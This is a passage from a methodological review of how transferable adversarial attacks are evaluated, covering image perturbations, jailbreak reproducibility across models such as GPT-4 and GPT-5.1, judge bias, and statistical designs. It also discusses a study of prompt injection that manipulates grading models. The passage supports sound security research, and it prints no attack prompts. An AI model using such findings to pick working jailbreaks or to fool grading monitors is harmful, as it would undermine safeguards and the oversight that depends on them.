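The title *One Attack to Fool Them All* is broader than the evidence. If an attack succeeds on all 24 targets, and they are independent random draws, the zero-success formula applied in reverse gives a 95% lower bound of $0.05^{1/24}$, or 88%, on the share of vulnerable models. Here too, the bound is weaker if the targets are related. The label "Gemini 3.1" refers to a preview of the smaller Flash-Lite version, and Nie and colleagues caution that results for one version do not measure others in the same family. They also say that their results do not establish that every unseen model is equally vulnerable.

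*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge to the 2024 findings. Cui, Li and colleagues pursued almost the same goal as Schaeffer and colleagues, a single image that jailbreaks many models across many harmful requests, and they report effective transfer from just one source model. They tested the attack on three commercial models and six open models from four families. The open models don't come from the Prismatic suite, so the choice of targets could explain part of the difference in results. If the result holds up, it refutes any claim that transferable image jailbreaks do not exist and weakens the claim that they are extremely difficult to obtain. It would not change the 2024 observation that the images Schaeffer and colleagues built failed on the models they tested.

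## Tuning, settings and the difference between reproducing and generalising

The images that Schaeffer and colleagues built might have transferred with another attack or other settings. Tuning can also make transfer look more general than it is, because an attack that an experimenter adjusts until it does well on her target models may do well only on those models.

### Tuning on the models that give the score

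Most attacks have several settings, such as the number of steps, the size of each step and how strongly to resize the image. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 versions of these settings on three target models and reports the version with the best average. Suppose also that every version has an average success rate of 40% over the whole population of models, with a standard deviation of 6 points from model to model. If these differences are independent, a version's average over three targets has a standard deviation of 6/√3, or 3.5 points. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the experimenter will report about 46.5%, although the same version will average 40% on new models.

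With $k$ versions, $t$ targets and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected inflation is

$$e_k \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where $e_k$ is the factor used earlier for the best of $k$ attack runs. With 12 targets instead of three, the inflation falls from 6.5 points to 3.2. It is also smaller if the versions resemble one another, because 20 similar versions offer fewer real choices.

Nothing in her results reveals the problem. The attack does fool those three models 46.5% of the time. She will get the same figure on new photographs, however many she uses, and so will another laboratory that downloads the same three networks. Only held-out targets, which played no part in choosing the settings, can show the drop. Without them, her attack would appear 6.5 points better than an equally good rival tuned on other models.

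The problem can also affect a whole field, because many papers have used the same few downloaded networks as targets. Even an author who tunes nothing builds on earlier attacks that attracted attention by doing well on those networks.

Some targeted attacks randomly transform the image while building the perturbation. Researchers call them "data-free" because they need no training data. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that the designers of these attacks typically use feedback from the target models to tune the transformations and settings. A real attacker with no access to the target would not have that feedback.

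Their alternative uses only the source model. They build adversarial images with one transformation, then put a different transformation, such as a rotation, in front of the same source and test whether the images still work. The altered source stands in for an unknown target. With settings chosen this way, they report an average targeted success rate of 83.0%, 14.2 points above the best earlier transformation method.

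If the earlier methods did benefit from feedback, the comparison favoured them. But Liu, Peng and colleagues also ran attacks for 900 steps instead of the usual 300, and they note that the extra steps help strong transformations like theirs. They also checked one of their two source-only measures against other models, so information from those models may have influenced the choice of method, even if it did not influence the individual settings. They have a competing attack, and their description of common practice gives no estimate of how far any earlier result would fall on held-out targets.

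Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, come closer to measuring that drop. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 attacks and uses ten models as both sources and targets. They tuned the settings on 500 images separate from the 5,000 test images, but on the same ten models as in their main results. They then tested the attacks on 15 other models.

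The conclusions stayed the same, except that the top two attacks changed places. On the original models, an attack called SE, built on the transformer DeiT-B, led LinBP, built on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, by 81.4% to 81.2%. On the new models, LinBP came first. A lead of 0.2 percentage points could easily reverse without any overfitting. Tuning on ten varied models therefore seems to have done little harm here, but an attack tuned on three similar convolutional networks might lose much more when tested on new models.

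### Comparing "A plus B" with B

In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that researchers who propose a new attack A often combine it with an older attack B and compare the combination with B alone. This shows whether A adds something to B, but not whether A is better than B. For example, the Admix paper compared Admix plus SI with SI alone. Admix mixes other images into the input, and SI rescales the pixel values.

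Zhao and colleagues checked the original papers for 23 attacks. Only ten compared the new attack directly with another of the same type, and eight did not compare it directly with any other attack. Some of these attacks were the first of their type and had few rivals. But DI, TI, SI, VT and Admix all work by altering the input, and none of the five papers compared its attack directly with an earlier one of that type.

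A later version of the study, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes the missing comparison. With ResNet-50 as the source, SI alone beat Admix alone by 2 to 8 points on all four undefended targets.

Comparing A plus B with B is still useful to an attacker who can combine attacks, but the result depends on what B contains. Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of input changes and optimisers, and found one that averaged 57.6% over all ten source models. Adding SI lowered this to 56.9%, and adding Admix, which includes SI, lowered it to 55.9%. SI and Admix may therefore improve a simple attack without improving a strong one.

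### How an early attack beat its successors

Attacks that alter the input can also process several altered copies of the image at each step and average the results. Each extra copy requires another pass through the source model. Zhao and colleagues noticed that researchers had compared Admix, SI and VT, which use several copies by default, with DI and TI running on one copy.

In the 2023 version, Zhao and colleagues give an example with Inception-v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target. VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images and DI with one copy on 65.38%, so VT appears 3 points better. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.46% and led by 8 points. The source, target and images stayed the same, so the reversal came entirely from the settings.

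How far the corrected result extends depends on the choice of models. With ResNet-50 as the source, DI beat TI, SI, VT and Admix on all four undefended targets, although it led VT by only 1 point on the vision transformer. Against DiffPure, a purification defence, VT led DI by 19.1% to 16.1%. On Google's commercial image service, Admix beat DI by 2 points and SI beat it by 1 point. The study's claim that DI outperforms all its similar successors therefore holds for the four undefended models but not for every target it tested.

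Li and colleagues tested why three newer attacks work by comparing each with a basic attack given equal computation. VT, for example, adds random noise to the image and computes 20 gradients at each step. A basic attack with the same kind of noise and the same number of gradients, but without the rest of VT's method, did better. IR and TAIG also did worse than equivalent baselines. The advantage of these attacks may therefore come mostly from averaging over altered images rather than from their proposed mechanisms.

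The number of steps can also favour one attack over another. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks reach their best results within ten steps and can then get worse, while other types of attack need longer. An experiment that stops after ten steps may therefore compare momentum attacks at their best with attacks that would still improve.

### When a better optimiser removes the lead

Researchers often test a new idea by adding it to a simple iterated attack. Li and colleagues did this, but then repeated the tests with their best combination of input changes and optimiser. The table gives average success rates for examples built on ResNet-50 and tested on the other nine models, with a budget of 8. All the targets classified the unaltered images correctly, so each rate is 100% minus the target accuracy the paper reports.

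| Addition to the attack | Simple optimiser | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| SGM | 27.4% | 68.0% |
| NAA | 29.7% | 62.0% |
| FIA | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| RFA | 52.5% | 57.0% |

NAA and FIA target the internal features that matter most to the source model's decision. RFA uses an adversarially trained source, and MoreBayesian fine-tunes the source so the attack can use many slightly different versions of it.

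With the simple optimiser, every addition helps and RFA is best by 16 points. With the stronger one, RFA is the worst choice, and NAA and FIA also do slightly worse than adding nothing. MoreBayesian and SGM still help, but less. The models are the same in both columns, so the choice of targets can't explain any of these changes. A paper that tested RFA only with the simple optimiser would have reported a real 40-point gain that disappears with the stronger optimiser.

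Other conclusions in the same benchmark depend on the source model. With the simple optimiser, FIA beats NAA on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but NAA beats FIA on the other eight sources, by 16 points on ConvNeXt-B. The effect of LinBP varies even more. With the stronger optimiser, adding LinBP raises the success rate by 15 points on ConvNeXt-B but lowers it by 37 points on EfficientNetV2-M.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the target models, as it did for LinBP and SGM. In Li and colleagues' tests, GAPF, which trains a separate network to produce perturbations, roughly matched the stronger optimiser on VGG-19 (93.8% against 92.9%) but did far worse on the transformer ViT-B (14.2% against 50.5%).

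### Unfair comparisons in the 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 review by Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks fail to beat older ones. VMI-FGSM, a version of VT that uses momentum, averaged 48.8% over the twelve models other than the source, while two later attacks, AdaMSI-FGM and AI-FGTM, averaged 34.9% and 31.0%. They take such results as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers.

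VMI-FGSM won on all twelve targets, so it would also have won with a different mix of these models. But this comparison may be unfair too, because VMI-FGSM averages many gradients at each step, whereas the review's descriptions suggest that AdaMSI-FGM and AI-FGTM use only one. The original momentum attack, which also uses one, averaged 33.1%. Compared with that attack, AdaMSI-FGM is a small improvement and AI-FGTM is no improvement.

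The benchmark also contradicts Zhao and colleagues on DI and Admix. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the source, with a budget of 16, to attack Inception-v3 and a ViT. Zhao and colleagues found DI ahead by 16 and 10 points on these two targets, while Wang and colleagues found Admix ahead by 11 and 5. Because the targets are nominally the same, the disagreement probably comes from the settings. Wang and colleagues ran both attacks untargeted for ten steps with momentum, and may have used more copies for Admix than for DI.

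Another of their results supports that explanation. DEM, which is essentially DI with several differently resized copies of the image, averaged 65.5% over the twelve targets, compared with 53.0% for Admix and 45.6% for DI. So DI, which seems outdated with a single copy, beats Admix when it uses several, as Zhao and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues also criticise comparing input-transformation attacks only with gradient-based ones, which tend to be weaker. They note that many recent attacks transfer better because they use more computation, and recommend reporting the amount used.

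### Three things that "reproducible" can mean

Researchers may call a result reproducible in any of these senses:

- **Rerunning:** the same code, on the same models and inputs, gives the same number.
- **Reimplementing:** someone else writes the attack again, runs it on the same models and gets a similar number.
- **Generalising:** the conclusion also holds on models that the original experiment did not include.

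Rerunning an experiment can reveal reporting errors and uncontrolled randomness, and reimplementing it can show that a result depends on a bug or on a detail missing from the paper. Neither tests the attack on other models. In the invented tuning example, a rerun and a reimplementation would both give about 46.5%, but the attack would average 40% on new models.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 30 published jailbreak attacks could be reimplemented and how they performed across models. They used AI agents to read each paper, write the code and check it. They then ran each attack in one of its paper's original settings and compared the success rates.

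The reproduced rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but gains and losses largely cancelled out. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, and the average absolute difference was 5.7 points. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six differed from it by more than 10.

The procedure also favoured higher rates. When an attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, Fang and colleagues had another agent look for mistakes and revise the code, but they did not do this when an attack exceeded its published rate by as much. For the six attacks checked this way, the average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points, which raises the average over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without the revisions, the attacks would have fallen slightly short of their published rates on average.

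The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks, so these were also not fully independent reimplementations. On five selected attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% with access to the code and 66.5% from the paper alone, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack, GTA, access to the code made a difference of 48.6 percentage points.

To see how widely the attacks worked, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 on ten target models, all from 2025 or earlier. Twenty attacks had a success rate of at least 50% on six or more models, and 13 had a rate of at least 70% on six or more. The attacks worked broadly on this list, but half of the ten models come from OpenAI, and 28 of the 30 reproduced results had already used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are both on the list. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, so a different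 choice of ten models could have given very different counts.

Some of the attacks also revise their prompts in response to the target's answers. Results from these attacks show that the method works on several models, but not that a fixed prompt transfers between them.

Fang and colleagues reproduced DeepInception's result on GPT-4, but the result did not generalise to GPT-5.1. DeepInception reported a 41.6% success rate on GPT-4, and Fang and colleagues measured 42.0%. On GPT-5.1, the success rate was 0%. Rerunning their code on the same version of GPT-4 would probably give about 42% again, but the attack would be no more effective on GPT-5.1.

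GPT-5.1 came out about two years after DeepInception, so its developer may have trained it to resist published attacks of this kind. Such training would not explain why JAIL-CON-CIT, an attack from October 2025, succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1. Its published success rate on GPT-4o was 92.0%, and Fang and colleagues measured 90.6%. The comparison across models used different requests and a different judge from the original experiment, but the high rate on GPT-5.1 shows that these changes did not disable the attack.

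### The same attack in different code

Two programs can implement the same attack and still give different results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing language models, reports that correcting several implementation errors raised an attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The model parameters, requests and attack algorithm stayed the same.

Most of these errors concern tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The suffix attack searches over sequences of tokens, but typed text can never produce some of these sequences, because the model would divide the text differently. Earlier programs checked the suffix on its own and missed problems where it joined the rest of the prompt. In 3,000 attack runs, checking the whole conversation rejected only about 2% more candidates, but it affected 94% of the runs.

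An error like this can distort a comparison if it affects one attack more than the other. Authors usually know their own attack best, so they may be less likely to notice a mistake in their implementation of an older one. A large lead for the new attack might then partly reflect that mistake, and the lead would reappear every time someone reran the code.

Even a correct program can give different answers when an experiment is repeated. Researchers often save time by sending a model several prompts of different lengths together. With a widely used method for doing this, Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token answers matched those it gave to the same prompts alone only 19% of the time. The corrected version raised this to 71%. Some models' standard prompts insert the current date, so the input changes when someone repeats the experiment later. The toolkit's developers warn that results may vary between computers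 even with every seed fixed.

Image experiments have similar problems. Earlier experimenters often skipped the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier would apply. When Li and colleagues restored these steps, the success rate of a simple attack built on ResNet-50 fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang and colleagues point out that saving adversarial images in an ordinary image format rounds the pixel values, and that some experimenters never do this. They also note that a popular software library now offers ResNets with new, more robust parameters. Two papers that report results on "ResNet-50" can therefore have attacked different models.

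### When the target or the judge changes

An experimenter can keep a copy of a downloaded network, but the developer of a hosted model can update it, add a filter or withdraw it. If a later attempt to reproduce a result fails, the new code might be wrong, the model might have changed, or the original result might have been luck. When Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4, for example, a change in the model was one possible reason. A successful reproduction is easier to interpret, because a change in the model is unlikely to exactly cancel an error in the code.

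An old result can sometimes be reproduced even after a hosted model has changed. Fang and colleagues reproduced three attacks from 2023 on GPT-4 more than two years later. Two came within 2 points of their published rates, while the third, ReNeLLM, exceeded its published rate by 13.5 points. They also warn that hosted models can give different answers to identical prompts, and that some papers leave out settings needed to repeat an experiment.

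The automated judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also change the result. Suppose an attack's true success rate is $p$, and the judge recognises a share $a$ of real successes but also counts a share $f$ of failures as successes. The measured rate is then

$$m = pa + (1-p)f$$

If an attack's true success rate is 20%, and the judge counts $a = 95\%$ of real successes and $f = 2\%$ of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 21%. A more lenient judge with the same $a$ but an $f$ of 20% gives 35% on the same responses. For a second attack with a true rate of 60%, the two judges give about 58% and 65%, so switching to the lenient judge also reduces the measured gap between the attacks from 37 points to 30.

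This matters in practice because researchers use many different judges. The companion package to *AdversariaLLM* includes 13 from earlier work and warns users when their setup differs from the original. Some judges are hosted models, so a later experimenter may be unable to use the same one. Fang and colleagues had to substitute GPT-4o for some of the original judges, including human judges in three cases. The reproduced rates in those three cases differed from the published ones by −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points, but the effect of changing the judge can't be separated from the effect of the new code using these figures alone.

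## Designs and analyses that support firmer conclusions

Experimenters who want to draw conclusions about models they have not tested have to plan for this before they build their first adversarial input, and most of that planning takes no computing time.

### Planning the experiment

Suppose a researcher believes that attack X transfers better than attack Y. She first writes down which models the claim covers, such as every image classifier with at least 10,000 downloads on a particular public site on 1 March. She also decides which success rate to report, because one set of results can give several.

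Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, attacked 60 detectors that try to tell real face images from manipulated ones. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and CW-EOT, which looks for changes that still work after small rotations and shifts. Averaged over sources, AutoAttack made a target miss 7.2% of the manipulated images it had caught before, and CW-EOT 19.5%. When they counted an image as a success if *any* of its altered versions fooled the target, the success rate was 96.4% with both attacks and all 59 other detectors as sources. It fell to 64.5% without the sources that shared the target's architecture or had trained on all of its manipulated images.

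The 7.2% and 19.5% are rates for an attacker who picks a source at random and sends one image. The 64.5% is the rate for an attacker who has 60 or 80 versions of each image, depending on the target, and tries them until one works. Sixty independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once 95% of the time, so a high rate of this kind does not mean that any single source is good. Mamede and colleagues call these rates upper bounds, and they are right that an average can hide a vulnerable target. But an experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make the same detector look safe or vulnerable.

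Next she samples families, and then models within each family. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across targets, which is a variance of 400, and that 300 of this comes from differences between families and 100 from differences within them. With $f$ families and $m$ models from each, targets contribute

$$\frac{300}{f} + \frac{100}{fm}$$

to the variance of the average. The table shows three ways to choose 30 targets.

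| Families | Models from each | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | ±44 |
| 10 | 3 | ±13 |
| 30 | 1 | ±7.5 |

Thirty models from three families give an estimate barely more precise than three unrelated models would, which is ±50. If some families are much more common in the population than others, the researcher should also set their weights at this stage.

The researcher then trains several copies of the model with each recipe, if she has enough compute. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of Google's language model BERT from different seeds, and each copy took about 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips. Because each copy can take this much compute, she should train extra copies mostly for comparisons where she wants to attribute a difference to the recipe.

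Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, which they name as a limitation. In their experiments, AutoAttack's success rate was 22.3 points higher when source and target had the same architecture. But detectors with the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining also appear to have started from the same pretrained parameters, which may explain some of the difference. Pretraining each architecture a second time would help to separate the effect of architecture from the effect of shared starting parameters.

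If the attack involves random choices, the researcher runs it several times on each source model and keeps every result. With a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, one run on each of three sources contributes 15/√3, or 8.7 points, to the standard error of the average. Five runs on each reduce that contribution to 15/√15, or 3.9 points.

She also sets aside whole model families before tuning anything. She tunes attacks X and Y with equal effort on the remaining models, then runs each once on the held-out families. Holding out single models is not enough, because an attack tuned on one ResNet has in effect been tuned on other ResNets too.

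A related check, done after the experiment, is to remove one group of models at a time and recalculate the results. Mamede and colleagues did this with detectors grouped by architecture and by training dataset. The main pattern held each time, so no single group was responsible for it. This check does not replace held-out families, because it cannot undo tuning that used all of them.

Finally, researchers can fix their comparisons in advance and correct for the number of them. Mamede and colleagues list 19 prespecified tests and adjust them with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 19, the next by 18 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. One test compared AutoAttack's transfer from transformers to CNNs with transfer in the opposite direction. The difference was −2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to −0.1. The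 unadjusted p-value is about 0.04, which a paper might have reported as a discovery, but the adjusted p-value is 0.28.

### Two ways to spend 15,000 tests

Testing one source against 3 targets with 5,000 inputs each takes 15,000 tests, the same number as testing it against 30 targets with 500 inputs each. With the same 20-point spread between targets, the interval for 3 targets is about ±50 points, as found earlier.

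With 30 targets, the inputs matter slightly more because there are fewer of them. At a success rate near 40%, a single result has a variance of about 2,400. In the worst case, all the targets find the same inputs easy or hard, so this noise does not average out across targets. The interval is then

$$\pm 2.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{400}{30} + \frac{2400}{500}} \approx \pm 8.7$$

or about ±9 points. It would be about ±7.5 if each target had its own 500 inputs, but she would then have to build 15,000 adversarial examples and could no longer compare targets on the same ones.

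The calculation assumes that the 30 targets are independent draws from the population, that the spread is 20 points, and that success rates roughly follow a bell curve. If the targets come from ten families of three, the interval is at least ±13 in the earlier example. The calculation also covers only one source, so its result doesn't apply to examples built on another.

Counting tests leaves out most of the computation, which goes into building the examples. To build one CW-EOT example on one source, Mamede and colleagues took 100 steps and used 10 transformed copies of the image at each, for about 1,000 gradient calculations. Testing the finished image takes one pass through each target. At that rate, the experiment with 3 targets needs about 5 million gradient calculations to build its 5,000 examples, while the one with 30 targets needs about 500,000 to build its 500.

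With the same amount of computation for building adversarial inputs as in the 3-target experiment, a researcher could attack ten sources and test 500 inputs from each on 30 targets. The 150,000 tests would take far less computation than the 5 million gradients needed to build the inputs. Most of the extra work is finding 30 suitable models and getting them to run.

### Three layouts for the same 24 models

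An experimenter with 24 models can pair them in several ways. The table uses the invented variance components from earlier (100 for sources, 400 for targets and 100 for pairs) and ignores uncertainty from inputs.

| Layout | Sources to attack | Pairs tested | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model with every other | 24 | 552 | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| 8 sources, 16 other models as targets | 8 | 128 | 6.2 |
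| 12 separate pairs | 12 | 12 | 7.1 |

The full matrix is the most precise, even at its upper figure of 5.4, which assumes that good sources also tend to be easy targets. The 8-by-16 layout needs a third as many attacks and loses relatively little precision. Separate pairs use the models least efficiently, but no two pairs share a model, so an ordinary t-test is valid if the pairs are independent.

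A full matrix of models lets researchers measure the effect of one shared property while holding the others fixed. Mamede and colleagues used 60 deepfake detectors, covering every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, and tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors with each attack. To measure the effect of a shared architecture, they grouped pairs by the source's and target's pretraining and training data. Within each group, they subtracted the average success rate of pairs with different architectures from that of pairs with the same one. They then averaged the differences over the 90 groups that contained both kinds of pair. They measured the effects of the other properties similarly.

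| Property shared by source and target | Gain with AutoAttack (points) | Gain with CW-EOT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (CNN or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Which models count as similar therefore depends on the attack. The researchers could not have found this with only one source or one attack. Their intervals treat the 60 detectors as the units that vary, which suits a claim about detectors made from these ingredients. A claim about new architectures would be based on only six architectures, and a claim about pretraining in general on only two kinds of pretraining.

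In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) had 36 architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training. They judged the full matrix of 72 by 72 models impractical, so they tested a structured subset, with four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets. Including both versions of each gave 8 sources and 16 targets. The table gives the target's average accuracy on 2,000 adversarial images, so lower figures mean better transfer. Each cell averages 32 source-target pairs.

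| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Comparisons within a column are sound because both rows use the same targets and photographs. Adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy by an extra 34.9 points on adversarially trained targets and 6.3 points on ordinary ones. Comparisons within a row are harder to interpret because the two kinds of target may also differ in accuracy on unaltered photographs.

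Awad and colleagues describe the advantage of adversarially trained sources as independent of architecture, but the 32 pairs in a cell involve only four source architectures. Even if the adversarially trained version was the better source in all four, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. Only one source architecture and one target architecture are transformers, so only one pair tests transfer from one adversarially trained transformer to another. Because every source is small and every target is large, the experiment cannot show whether large models would be better or worse sources.

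In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) trained 20 separate pairs of models for each setting, all small classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained the two models in each pair together, controlling how similar their gradients were (a gradient shows which pixel changes affect a model's output most).

With an iterated attack and no control over the gradients, 26.8% of examples transferred from the first model in a pair to the second. Training the gradients to be perpendicular reduced the rate to 11.7%. If the published ± figures, 10.8 and 6.4 points, are standard deviations across pairs, the 95% interval for this 15.1-point reduction is about 9 to 21 points.

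Their theory suggested that gradients pointing in opposite directions would protect the models even better, but transfer rose to 43.5%. With only one pair per setting, the comparison would have missed this increase by chance about one time in seven. The 20 pairs provide good evidence about different seeds but none about other architectures, because all 40 models in each setting had the same architecture. Adam and colleagues expected transfer to be even lower between different architectures but did not test this.

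### Paired differences and mixed-effects models

A small experiment that compares two attacks needs only a simple analysis:

1. For each target, average each attack's success rate over the same sources and inputs.
2. Subtract Y's rate from X's, which leaves one lead per target.
3. Average the leads, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of targets.
4. Multiply by the value from the t distribution to get the interval.

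This assumes that the targets are independent and that the leads roughly follow a bell curve. It also treats the sources as fixed, so the result applies only to examples built on them. If several targets are related, she can average the leads within each family and use one lead per family. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of LinBP and SGM, this gives LinBP an average lead of 4.6 points across the four types of target, with an interval of about ±14 points.

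A mixed-effects model can allow for sources and targets at once. Let $L_{st}$ be X's lead over Y from source $s$ to target $t$:

$$L_{st} = \beta + u_s + v_t + w_{st}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average lead in the population, $u_s$ and $v_t$ are how far the lead departs from it on a particular source and target, and $w_{st}$ is whatever remains for the pair. The model treats $u_s$, $v_t$ and $w_{st}$ as independent draws from bell curves centred on zero. Software estimates the variance of each curve and uses all three to calculate the standard error of $\beta$. If the standard deviations are 4 points for sources, 10 for targets and 5 for pairs, an experiment with 3 sources and 10 targets has a standard error of

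$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{3} + \frac{10^2}{10} + \frac{5^2}{30}} \approx 4.0$$

and an interval of about ±9 points.

An experimenter can also fit such a model to individual successes and failures. An easy mistake is to let only the overall success rate vary between targets, because this forces X's lead to be the same on all of them and makes the interval too narrow. The lead must vary between targets too, as it does in the equation above. When the same models serve as sources and targets, the statistical model should also allow a model's $u$ and $v$ to be correlated.

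Three targets are too few to estimate the variance. If their leads have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 10 to 126 points. With 30 targets, it runs from about 16 to 27. When there are few targets, software sometimes estimates a variance of exactly zero, and the analysis then treats the targets as if they did not differ.

Mixed-effects models also depend on having the right form. In *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013) found that, on simulated data about pairs, such a model was more precise than simpler methods when its assumptions held. When the true relationship curved slightly but the model assumed a straight line, its standard errors were much too small. When they tried to fit a mixed-effects model to a large dataset about conflicts between countries, they had no estimate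 after days on a computing cluster.

### Resampling models and inputs together

Bootstrapping replaces the bell curves with repeated draws from the data. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for experiments in which both the trained copies and the test examples are samples:

1. Draw as many copies as the experiment has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
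2. Draw the test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the result for the drawn copies on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

If two methods start from the same trained copies, the researcher uses the same draws for both. If each method has its own copies, she draws copies separately for each method but uses the same examples for both. If one method has only a single copy, she can compare the other method with that copy, but she can't tell how much the single-copy method's results would vary from copy to copy.

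Sellam and colleagues compared two ways to reduce gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. One gave BERT extra training on text with swapped pronouns, and the other trained it on such text from the start. Training from the start appeared to reduce bias more. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when the researchers resampled only the 25 seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The difference was therefore significant only with the occupations held fixed.

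For a transfer matrix, the experimenter draws sources, targets and inputs separately. If the same models serve as both sources and targets, she draws each model once, taking its row and column together, and excludes cells where the source and target are the same model.

A researcher can also hold some factors fixed, provided she says so. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested whether presenting untrusted text as the output of a software tool makes language models that grade answers harder to manipulate. For each grading model and prompt layout, they ran an automated search six times with each of three attacker models, for a total of 18 attack runs. They tested the best attack from each run on 60 new questions. Every attack was built and tested on the same grading model, so this is not transfer between models, but the analysis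 would work for transfer too.

Gros and Gleave resampled the runs and the questions 10,000 times. Each resample kept six runs for each attacker and used the same questions for all layouts. The intervals therefore apply to new runs by these three attackers and new questions of the same kind, but not to a fourth attacker, as Gros and Gleave acknowledge.

When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, attacks succeeded 28% of the time with everything in one ordinary message and 60% with the tool layout, a difference of 31.6 points (interval 13.1 to 49.9). The interval is wide because the success rates of individual runs had standard deviations of 36 and 39 points. Gros and Gleave also report the 75th percentile of the runs, because an attacker who can retry will do better than average. It was 97% for the tool layout. They avoided using the single best run because one lucky search could determine it.

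The mathematical result behind the Multi-Bootstrap assumes many copies and many examples, and the method fails badly with few models. Suppose three targets have success rates of 25%, 45% and 65%. Drawing three targets with replacement gives only ten different combinations, and one draw in 27 contains the 25% target three times. The usual 95% bootstrap interval therefore runs from 25% to 65%, or ±20 points, compared with ±50 from the t distribution. More resampling cannot widen the interval, because every average of these three rates lies between 25% and 65%.

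### Standard errors for pairs that share a model

Aronow and colleagues developed another method for pairs of countries, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others. A strong source or an easy target has the same effect on a transfer matrix. For an average success rate, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the average from every pair's success rate, and call the remainder for pair $p$ its residual, $e_p$.
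2. Multiply each residual by itself and by the residual of every other pair that shares a model with it.
3. Add up all these products, and divide by the square of the number of pairs, $P$.

As a formula, this is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar{R}) = \frac{1}{P^2} \sum_p \sum_q I_{pq}\, e_p e_q$$

where $I_{pq}$ is 1 if pairs $p$ and $q$ have at least one model in common and 0 otherwise. If the pairs were independent, only the products of residuals with themselves would matter. The method does not need bell curves or separate terms for sources and targets, but it does assume that pairs with no model in common are independent. That fails when the models themselves are related.

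The correction can be large. Aronow and colleagues reanalysed a study of 39,988 yearly observations on 1,178 pairs of countries. Standard errors that allowed for pairs sharing a country, and for repeated observations of the same pair, were 2.3 to 4.4 times as large as those that allowed for neither. One of the study's findings, about membership of international organisations, was no longer statistically significant.

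In their simulations, the method became reliable with about 50 to 100 units, which here are models. The invented matrix for A, B and C from the first section shows what happens with three. Its six transfer rates average 27.5%, with a standard error of 3.8 points if they are treated as independent. The method instead estimates a standard error of exactly zero. With three models, any two pairs share at least one model, so the formula adds up every possible product of two residuals. That total equals the square of the residuals' sum, which is zero.

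Mamede and colleagues used a related method, the jackknife. They removed one detector at a time, both as source and as target, and recalculated the result. If $\hat{\Delta}_{(-g)}$ is the result without detector $g$, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of these results, and $G$ is the number of detectors, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \left(\hat{\Delta}_{(-g)} - \bar{\Delta}\right)^2}$$

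For the invented matrix, the average is 27.5% without A, 20% without B and 35% without C, so the jackknife standard error is 8.7 points. This is more believable than zero, but it is based on only three values. The jackknife also assumes that the models are independent. If several models are related, a researcher can remove a whole family at a time.

### Cost, closed models and missing lists

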